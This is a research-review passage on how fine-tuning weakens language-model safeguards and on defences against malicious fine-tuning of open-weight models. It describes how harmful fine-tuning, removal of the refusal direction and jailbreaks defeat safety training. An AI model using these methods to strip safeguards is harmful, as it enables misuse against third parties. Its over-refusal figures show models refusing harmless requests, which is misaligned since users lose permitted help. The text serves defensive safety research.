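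The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. Bach and colleagues think the gradients are large because such short answers differ from the long ones a chat model tends to write.

Short answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because labelling film reviews takes only a word or two and did the least damage in Alssum and colleagues' tests. That low figure may be misleading. A model that has just been trained to label reviews, with three passes through the data, might respond to a harmful request with "negative", which a judge would count as safe even though the model hasn't refused.

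### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to complete code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. Each task had 5,000 examples. They trained a LoRA correction for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They repeated this for all six possible task orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. An automatic judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

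Without any protection, both models became less safe in every task order. On average, the attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Mistral's rate rose less, but it had less room to rise because the model already complied with about half the harmful requests. The next table groups the results by the final task, with each average covering two orders.

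| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | Code last (%) | Summaries last (%) | Science questions last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 63 | 68 | 75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 22 | 31 | 48 |

How much a task weakens a model's safeguards can depend heavily on what the model learned before it. Attacks on Llama succeeded 10.4% of the time after it learned science questions as its first task, but an average of 47.7% of the time when it learned them last. A developer who tested each task separately could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the whole series. A series of similar tasks can also weaken safeguards. Training on three successive batches of code raised the attack success rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, with only a third as much data in total.

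The rate didn't rise at every step. In one task order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% when it learned code, the last task. This doesn't necessarily mean that it refused more often, because a model that has just learned to complete code may respond to a harmful request with irrelevant code, much as the review labeller might respond with a label.

### Replaying safe answers or matching the original model

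Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's protection uses a fixed set of 500 safety examples, which they mixed into the training data for every task. It contains 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. The training loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big)}_{\text{new task}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big)}_{\text{replay}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r\big)}_{\text{output matching}}$$

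X and Y are the inputs and correct answers for the new task, and X_r and Y_r are those in the safety set. The model's output f_θ consists of logits, the scores for every possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability. Z_r contains the original model's logits for the safety examples, and MSE is the average squared difference between those and the current model's. Setting α or β to 0 removes its term, and setting it to 1 includes it.

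Both terms use the same 500 examples but have different targets. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 70% of the time. The replay loss is 0.36 at that probability and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps pushing the model towards refusal. The output-matching loss is zero when the logits are unchanged, so it discourages the model from refusing more or less often than the original.

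The table gives results averaged over three of the orders. The refusal columns show the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused. OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, is much harder than XSTest for some models.

| Training | Mistral: attacks succeed | Mistral: XSTest refused | Mistral: OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama: attacks succeed | Llama: XSTest refused | Llama: OR-Bench-Hard refused |
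|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| With replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| With output matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Replay cut attack success by 51.1 points compared with the original Mistral, but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4 points. Output matching changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. Replay therefore gave Mistral safeguards it had never had. Output matching mostly preserved the original safeguards, which offered little protection because the model already complied with half of all harmful requests.

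Output matching worked better on Llama, which started with stronger safeguards, but it also preserved that model's over-refusal. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, and unprotected fine-tuning on the new tasks reduced this to 11.1%. Output matching undid that large improvement. Compared with unprotected fine-tuning, it lowered Llama's attack success by 33.4 points but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 63.8 points. On XSTest, refusals rose by only one point, so the effect on users depends greatly on which harmless requests they make.

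On Llama, combining the two methods is clearly better than replay alone. Attacks succeed about as rarely, and refusals on XSTest fall from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, the combination also reduces over-refusal, but attack success rises from 1.0% to 7.1%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe the effects of replay and output matching as non-additive. This was almost inevitable for attack success. Replay alone lowered Mistral's rate by 68.6 points compared with unprotected fine-tuning, but output matching alone lowered it to 46.7%, so adding replay could not remove another 68.6 points. The over-refusal result is more informative because no such limit applied. Depending on the model, replay raised refusals on XSTest by 21 to 25 points without output matching and by 6 to 9 points with it.

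The mix of safety examples also matters. In two of the task orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both methods with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples instead of 350 and 150. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

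The style of the examples may also be part of the problem. The harmful requests in the safety set are plain, while the harmless ones are written to look like jailbreaks, so a model could partly learn to refuse short, blunt requests and answer elaborate ones. This would help explain why it refuses so many harmless questions in XSTest, which are mostly short and direct. It would also be dangerous, because real jailbreaks are often elaborate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test this, but R2D2 had learned a similar shortcut.

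The contrast between the two methods held across three random seeds for one task order, and with a third model, Gemma-2-9B. Gemma complied with only 2.1% of harmful requests at the start, so replay had little room to lower that rate. Replay lowered it to 1.2% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6%.

### How well the protected models learned

Neither replay nor output matching noticeably reduced learning. Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored 9.8 out of 100 for how closely its code matched the correct completion. It scored 54.1 after unprotected training and between 53.2 and 53.9 with one or both methods. Llama's score rose from 7.3 to 52.8 without protection and to between 53.4 and 53.9 with it. Scores for summaries and science questions were also similar across the methods. On earlier tasks, the protected models' scores fell by at most 1.2 points on average from their best,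 compared with up to 2.3 without protection.

The studies of adversarial training left out this kind of comparison, in which both models had to learn the same new tasks. It shows that a model can learn three ordinary tasks while keeping its refusals. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the model learns, because all versions made three passes through the data and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared their final scores. A method that slowed learning early could still catch up by then. The protected runs also made about 10% more weight updates per task, because of the extra examples.

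A developer who checked only the task scores would also have missed the over-refusal. With both methods, Mistral's code score was within a point of the unprotected model's, but it refused 60.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 3.9% for the unprotected model. None of the three tasks includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model can do well on all of them and still refuse a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

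### Tracking the refusal direction

It would be convenient if developers could check a model's safeguards by looking inside it. Arditi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this might be possible, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took the average of a model's internal vectors for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The resulting vector r is the refusal direction. Removing it from the model's activity nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the removal turns each internal vector x into

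$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

For example, if r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4). The model keeps everything in x except the part that lies along r̂.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the direction after fine-tuning and compared it with the original. A similarity of 1 means the direction hasn't turned. They also removed each fine-tuned model's own direction and measured how many of its refusals disappeared.

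| Training | Mistral: similarity to original | Mistral: attacks succeed (%) | Llama: similarity to original | Llama: attacks succeed (%) | Llama: refusals lost on removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1 | 1.000 | 5.8 | 69 |
| New tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6 | 0.891 | 38.3 | 65 |
| With replay | 0.718 | 1.0 | 0.827 | 1.2 | 6 |
| With output matching | 0.976 | 46.7 | 0.995 | 4.9 | 71 |
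| With both | 0.960 | 7.1 | 0.992 | 1.4 | 54 |

How far the direction turns is a poor guide to safety. On Mistral, unprotected fine-tuning and replay turned it by about the same amount, but attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time after unprotected fine-tuning and 1.0% after replay. Output matching kept the direction closest to the original, yet left Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests.

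Replay seems to have changed how Llama refuses (last column). Removing the direction eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals, but only 6% after replay. The refusals may now depend on several directions, a different single direction, or another layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined one layer per model and used 60 harmful requests, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. On Mistral, removal eliminated 19% of refusals after replay and 32% after output matching, a much smaller difference than on Llama.

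### Protection without the same trade-off

The alternatives differ mainly in whether they need stored safety examples and in how tightly they restrict new learning. Alssum and colleagues compared several on a single new task. Their version of output matching is close to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. A-GEM also uses stored safety examples, but only to check each update. It calculates the gradient g for the new task and the gradient s for the safety examples. If their product gᵀs is negative, a step that helps the task would make the model less safe, so A-GEM replaces g with

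$$g-\frac{g^{\top}s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

If g is (2, −1) and s is (0, 1), dropping the −1 component, which conflicts with safety, leaves an update of (2, 0).

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no stored safety examples. It keeps the model's final hidden vectors on the new task's data close to those of the original model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. The table gives the attack success rate and then the task score for Llama-2-7B, both in percent.

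| Method | School mathematics | Film reviews | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Output matching | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

Restricting weights with EWC barely protected the model's safeguards from the mathematics data and prevented most of the learning from the code data. The other three methods kept attack success below 5% with a modest loss in task performance. Alssum and colleagues say that output matching and A-GEM lowered scores by less than two points on every task, but on mathematics they lowered them by 2.8 and 2.2 points. With only 500 test questions, those losses could be partly due to chance.

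Output matching looks far safer here than it did on Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, probably because the starting models differed. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their model on 10,000 safety examples, so output matching preserved behaviour that was already safe. A developer whose model has weak safeguards could also train it on safety examples before starting on new tasks, though this might cause over-refusal.

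Over-refusal is harder to compare because Alssum and colleagues measured it only in runs where a tenth of the training data was deliberately harmful. In those runs, models trained with output matching refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests, averaged over three tests. Models trained with LwF refused only 1.4% to 3.0%, close to the unprotected model's rate of about 1%. This makes LwF attractive when the data are mostly clean, but its safeguards collapsed when a fifth of the data was harmful.

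Bach and colleagues' method also needs no safety examples. It leaves out the training data most likely to cause damage. For each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, calculate gradients for the rest, and train on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested the method on a series of four tasks: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The following table shows attack success and task scores averaged over the stages of training. The random version also trains on part of the data, but doesn't choose it by gradient.

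| Model | Attacks succeed: all data / random / selected (%) | Task score: all data / random / selected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 / 31.1 / 10.2 | 59.1 / 58.9 / 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 / 31.9 / 18.3 | 46.5 / 46.8 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 / 11.8 / 6.0 | 54.2 / 55.0 / 58.1 |

Using less data accounts for some of the improvement, but selecting examples by gradient helps much more. Gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens large gradients, reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%. This suggests that large-gradient examples change the weights in a harmful direction, as well as by a large amount.

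On Qwen3-4B, the model trained on selected data finished with a higher average task score than the one trained on all the data because later tasks damaged its earlier skills less, not because it learned more. Its average was lower after the mathematics task (58.2 compared with 60.7) but higher by the end of the series (58.5 compared with 50.6). Discarding most of the data can therefore help a model that has many more tasks to learn, but may be a poor choice for one that has to learn a single task as well as possible.

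The protection is also incomplete, since Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 18.3% of harmful requests on average. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced this to 13.3% but also lowered task scores by about two points. The method needs 51% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the protection during training. Their method combines the loss on the new data with a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs:

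$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

KL measures how far the model's output probabilities π_θ have moved from the original model's, π_ref. The risk score s runs from 0 to 1 and comes either from another language model that judges the outputs or from a simple classifier that uses the original model's internal vectors from before that model answers. If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14, so the model is fairly free to learn from it. A batch with a risk of 0.9 gets a β of 0.82, and the penalty dominates.

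Varying the penalty makes good sense for deliberately harmful data, which Goel and colleagues used in their main experiments. It is less obviously suited to a series of harmless tasks. Any judge of harmful content would rate school mathematics as safe, so the penalty would be near its minimum, yet mathematics did the most damage in Alssum and colleagues' tests. A high enough minimum might prevent this, but it would also restrict learning on every task, which the varying penalty is meant to avoid. Goel and colleagues argue that the conflict between safety and usefulness comes from fixed penalties and is not fundamental. When harmless data erodes safeguards, a risk score based on gradients might work better than one based on content.

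Developers can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares each weight update with the change that instruction and safety training originally made, and projects updates that differ too much from it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their unprotected models. Llama's attack success fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral became slightly less safe at the same setting. A stricter setting brought its safety back to about the original level in one task order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how the projection affected performance on the tasks the models had learned.

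### Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's attack success rate measures how often a model complies with direct requests, which nobody disguised or optimised against the model. Their original Llama-3-8B complied with only 5.8% of these requests, while Dékány and colleagues found that at least one jailbreak worked on 90% of requests against an undefended Llama3-8B. Output matching may therefore preserve a model's refusals of direct requests but leave it easy to jailbreak. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that their results don't establish robustness to adaptive attacks and recommend testing with GCG and multi-turn attacks.

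Bach and colleagues come a little closer to testing adversarial inputs, because they say their HarmBench test includes optimised jailbreaks as well as direct requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time after unprotected fine-tuning and 5.0% after fine-tuning on selected data. But they don't report results for jailbreaks and direct requests separately, so the improvement could come mostly from the direct requests.

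Some evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's resistance to attacks as well as its refusal of harmful requests. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on mathematics or programming, then tested them on classification tasks with slightly altered text, such as "dreadfull" for "dreadful". Fine-tuning often made the models lose more accuracy under these attacks.

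They also described immoral acts to the models, added instructions meant to override the models' safeguards, and asked whether each act was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter base model approved of 10.2% of the acts before fine-tuning and 91.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics. This increase doesn't by itself show that the safeguards collapsed, because the measure counts only immoral acts. A model that answered "not wrong" to everything would score 100%, whether or not the instructions affected it.

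Safeguards can weaken even without a separate round of fine-tuning. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that briefly updating a model's weights at inference, even on an unaltered prompt, can make harmful answers more likely, though the larger models they tested barely changed.

All these models had only ordinary safety training. No published study appears to have fine-tuned an adversarially trained language model, such as one trained with CAT or MixAT, on harmless data, then repeated the original attacks and measured how well it learned the new task. It is therefore unknown whether such a model would stay robust, or whether it would learn as well as one without adversarial training.

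Fine-tuning on new tasks may well reduce robustness. Image classifiers easily lose theirs when they learn new tasks, and Malik and colleagues' robust vision encoder lost some too. Qi and colleagues' explanation also suggests a loss, because CAT trains the model to start with a fixed refusal. If much of the model's robustness depends on those first tokens, teaching it to begin its answers differently could undo that robustness. But adversarial training also teaches the model to make harmful answers less likely under attack, and that effect might last longer.

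Replay seems the most natural way to protect an adversarially trained model, but a fixed set of 500 plain requests may not be enough. The set would probably need attacked requests too, and old attacks become less useful as the weights change, as they did with MixAT. A developer might therefore have to rerun the inner search during every round of fine-tuning, which would increase the compute needed to learn each new task.

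The missing experiment would not be difficult for a model of this size. Researchers could take Llama3-8B with and without MixAT, teach both versions the same three tasks, and record their scores every hundred updates rather than only at the end. They could then generate new GCG, PAIR and PAP attacks against each version's new weights and repeat XSTest. Fine-tuning might reduce the MixAT version's over-refusal, as it did for Llama on OR-Bench-Hard, so researchers would need to check whether the extra answers were to harmless or harmful requests.

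## Blocking harmful fine-tuning while allowing harmless fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, can fine-tune it on any data. A law firm can fine-tune it on contracts, and someone else can use the same procedure to train it to comply with harmful requests. In the second case, the adversarial input is the training data. The developer wants the model to learn from the first dataset but not the second, and has to build this in before release because nobody supervises the fine-tuning afterwards.

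Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive both deliberate changes to the model and the accidental erosion that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause. Current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. There is much less evidence on how well defended models learn harmless tasks. The few direct scores come from one small model and range from about a quarter of an ordinary model's score to more than double it.

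### Two ways to make the attack fail

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by whether they are mainly meant to prevent the model from being harmful or from being capable.

Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Vaccine trains the model to refuse harmful requests while perturbing its internal vectors, so that the refusals survive small changes. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment, unrelated to the pixel attack of the same name) perturbs the weights instead and focuses on the safety examples the model handles worst. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks that last many steps.

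Self-destruction defences let the model learn harmful behaviour but are designed to make it lose its general ability in the process. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so a request for burglary tips might get a soup recipe. If an attacker fine-tunes the model to stop giving these answers, its ability to follow instructions should also get worse. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful data and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, so a training step that improves the model on one makes it worse on the other.

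A model designed to self-destruct when fine-tuning pushes it in a harmful direction might also collapse during harmless training, such as the law firm's. Harmless mathematics data can weaken refusals, so updates from harmless and harmful data must sometimes push the weights in similar directions.

### Simulating the attack before release

Several defences of both kinds add a simulated attack to safety training. Zloczower and colleagues write their loss as

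$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$$

L_align is the usual loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. θ′ is the weights after simulated fine-tuning on the harmful data 𝒟_h. R penalises whatever the defender doesn't want at θ′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is adversarial training in which the attack changes the weights instead of the input.

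Booster simulates one training step on harmful examples and penalises the resulting drop, R, in the loss on harmful answers. Suppose the developer takes this step on a copy of the model and the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, so R is 0.4. If the alignment loss L_align is 1.2 and the penalty weight λ is 5, the total loss L_align + λR is 3.2. The developer discards the copy and updates the original weights to reduce this total. If the same simulated step later lowers the harmful loss only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty λR has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5. For small steps, R is roughly proportional to the length of the harmful loss's gradient, so penalising R favours weights at which that gradient is small.

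CTRAP uses the same formula to make a model self-destruct. After the simulated step, it trains the attacked copy to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversations. The released model should behave normally unless harmful fine-tuning makes it useless.

Booster and CTRAP both simulate one fine-tuning step, but a real attacker can take thousands. Even if the harmful loss is almost flat near the released weights, it may fall steeply further away.

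### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning) on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

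All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The defences often did little to delay the rise, which usually came during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

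The smallest rises hardly count as successful attacks, though, and some attacks also damaged the model. The table shows four results at the highest learning rate. General ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
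| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama-2, since the attacker's model became more harmful and more capable. Under CTRAP, the attacker's model lost some ability but was still usable. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker's model did little better than guessing. Self-destruction defences aim for this result, although VAA is an anchoring defence.

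VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence also lowered the model's general ability, which started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that their longest attack was limited, so VAA might still fail against a longer one.

The researchers used one random seed and one harmful dataset, and they chose the settings of four defences partly with the same questions they used to measure general ability. These limits make the ranking of the defences uncertain but don't much weaken the main result, which appeared on all four models. The experiment shows that resisting a short attack is poor evidence of resisting a longer one. The attacker chooses the attack's length after release, so the developer can't simply train for longer in response. The experiment doesn't prove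 the researchers' explanation, which is that training carries the model out of the region its defence protects.

### Testing many attacks on each model

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them defended, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Each time, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This excludes attacks that succeed only by making the model much less capable.

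Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences using the settings from the original papers. With four of them, including Booster and SDD, the average StrongREJECT score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model but had no effect on Qwen3. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

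Some defences also make a model much less capable in general, even before any attack. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of the drop came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The benefit was that its worst result under attack was 0.12 lower.

Defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it reached 0.07 on Qwen3-8B instead of 0.56. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could therefore still protect a company whose training data accidentally include a few harmful examples.

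### Scaling up the simulated attack

One reply to these failures is to simulate a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how far each weight moved. This displacement, δ, is the attack vector. The developer then makes 1,000 updates to the original weights with the loss

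$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta+\delta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

where CE is the cross-entropy on safe answers and α is 0.5. For example, if the simulated attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.6, its part of δ is 0.6. PATCHER trains the model to answer safely both with the weight as it is and with 0.6 added. If training moves the weight to 1.5, PATCHER uses 1.5 and 2.1. After 1,000 updates it runs a new attack, and it repeats the whole cycle 15 times.

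Reusing δ reduces training time. PATCHER takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the attack and defence run in parallel on separate processors. A simulated attack of only 50 steps gave little protection, and increasing it to 300 steps produced most of the benefit.

PATCHER's developers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B by fine-tuning all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of requests, was 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. For Llama3-8B, the rates were 77% and 46%.

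These improvements depend heavily on the judge. Four other language models also rated the attacked Qwen models' answers, and on average each rated 14% to 22% as harmful with ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% with PATCHER. By these ratings, PATCHER prevented about a quarter of the harmful answers, compared with three fifths by the main judge's ratings. PATCHER's protection also weakened when the attacker used more data or a higher learning rate. At five times the usual learning rate, attacks succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary safety training.

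PATCHER also helped against jailbreaks in the prompt, which it never trained on. GCG's success rate was 15.0%, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training, and PAIR's was 53.5%, compared with 95.5%. The GCG attack ran for only 50 rounds, compared with the 500 that MixAT faced, but the results suggest that resistance to changed weights and resistance to changed inputs partly overlap.

### How well protected models learn harmless tasks

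TamperBench includes harmless fine-tuning, but its main results report how harmful the model became, not how well it learned the harmless task. The PATCHER experiments provide more direct evidence because they test the same small model after fine-tuning on mixtures of harmful and harmless data.

The table compares ordinary safety training, which has no special protection against tampering, with four defences. In the two mathematics columns, the attacker used a small LoRA correction, and each cell gives the percentage of problems the model solved, followed by the attack success rate. In the last two columns, the harmless part of the data was general instructions. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

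| Safety training | Mathematics / attacks succeed, low learning rate (%) | Mathematics / attacks succeed, higher learning rate (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.0 / 1.3 | 9.0 / 67.5 | 13.3 | 35.7 |
| Vaccine | 29.1 / 16.5 | 22.1 / 78.7 | 14.6 | 28.2 |
| Booster | 8.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 62.7 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| TAR | not tested | not tested | 20.7 | 27.7 |
| PATCHER | 16.6 / 0.7 | 19.1 / 61.0 | 13.7 | 41.9 |

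Vaccine's model did best at mathematics but also gave the most harmful answers. Booster's model did worst at mathematics and gave few harmful answers at the low learning rate. We would expect this if the defences mainly change how easily the model learns anything from a small update. Booster's weaker mathematics performance is hard to justify, because at the higher learning rate its model solved almost no problems and still complied with most harmful requests.

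PATCHER is a partial exception to this pattern. At the low learning rate it matched ordinary safety training on mathematics, and at the higher rate it did better on both measures. With LoRA, PATCHER's model solved 16.6% of the problems and the ordinary model solved 16.0%. When PATCHER's developers updated all the weights instead, its model solved 29.6%, and they report that it learned about as well as the ordinary model. They suspect that training a model to withstand small changes makes low-rank updates too weak to teach it much. That may explain Booster's scores, but it probably doesn't explain PATCHER's lower score with LoRA, since the ordinary model scored about the same.

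The MMLU scores mainly measure how much knowledge the models kept. They measure little of what the models learned, because the harmless data didn't teach most of what MMLU tests. Guessing would score about 25%, so Booster's 14.6% suggests that its model often failed to give a usable answer.

These figures are weak evidence of how the defence would affect the law firm's fine-tuning, because the firm's data would not include harmful examples. A fifth of the default training mixture was harmful, and a defence that reacts to those examples may also disrupt learning from the harmless ones. The table also lacks scores from before fine-tuning, so a high score could reflect what the model already knew. Clearer evidence would require comparing the protected model with an unprotected copy after fine-tuning both on harmless data alone.

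### Why general ability at release is a poor guide

Most defence papers report that the protected model still answers ordinary questions well. This shows what the model can do now, but not what happens when someone changes its weights.

A model's weights can be changed before release so that its outputs stay the same but fine-tuning breaks it. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Changing a to 1,000 and b to 0.001 leaves every output the same. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1.1, one training step with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the original model's output from 1 to about 1.02. The same step changes the altered model's b from 0.001 to about 10, so its output jumps to about 10,000.

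*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a defence called SpecDef. SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the factors by which a few layers stretch their inputs, then adds layers that cancel the change. Even multiplying these factors by a billion changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on ordinary tests by at most one point. But with a multiplier of only 10,000, the model collapsed when it was fine-tuned to restore hazardous knowledge it had unlearned. This happened at every learning rate tested, usually within about ten steps.

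A much lower learning rate would avoid the collapse in the tiny model. In a real network, however, such a low rate would barely change the other weights, and Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶.

Low ability at release doesn't prove that a model can't learn, either. Vaccine's version of Llama-2 gained almost nine percentage points in general ability while Zloczower and colleagues trained it only on harmful answers. The defence had apparently suppressed some of the model's ability without removing it.

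### Limits on slowing harmful learning

Rosati and colleagues treat a broad class of defences as ways to increase the number of steps that fine-tuning needs. This number grows with the sharpest curvature of the loss, and SpecDef changes the weights to increase that curvature. They prove, under fairly standard assumptions about the network, that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo such a defence using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. Slowing fine-tuning can therefore deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but it can't provide strong security against more capable ones.

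The theorem is about attackers, but the defence also affects harmless users. SpecDef doesn't use any harmful data, so it can't distinguish the law firm's contracts from an attacker's examples. Its definition requires slower learning on every kind of data. Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defender, which makes sense if an attacker is training it, but the same collapse would leave the law firm with a ruined model.

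They suggest that slowing is still useful for preventing accidental misuse when there is no attacker. But the people fine-tuning would then mostly be harmless users, who would face the full slowdown. The law firm could undo the defence as an attacker would, but it is less likely to know how or to realise that it needs to.

It may still be possible to block harmful learning without blocking harmless learning. Rosati and colleagues don't rule out slowing learning on only certain kinds of data, but conclude that stronger protection will need methods other than controlling the speed of learning. A selective defence would have to recognise harmful training examples, which is hard when they look like harmless ones, as with the pharmacist's and the poisoner's questions about overdoses.

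### Blocking the gradient from harmful examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to block only harmful fine-tuning. They place a gate after the model's last layer that lets answers through normally but stops the training signal from harmful examples before it reaches the layers below. The model can still process those examples, but these layers don't learn from them.

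To build the gate, they collect the internal vectors of known harmful examples and find directions in which these vectors have no component. Mathematicians call the set of such directions a null space. A matrix W keeps only the part of a vector h that lies in those directions, and the gate blocks the example if

$$\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\le\tau$$

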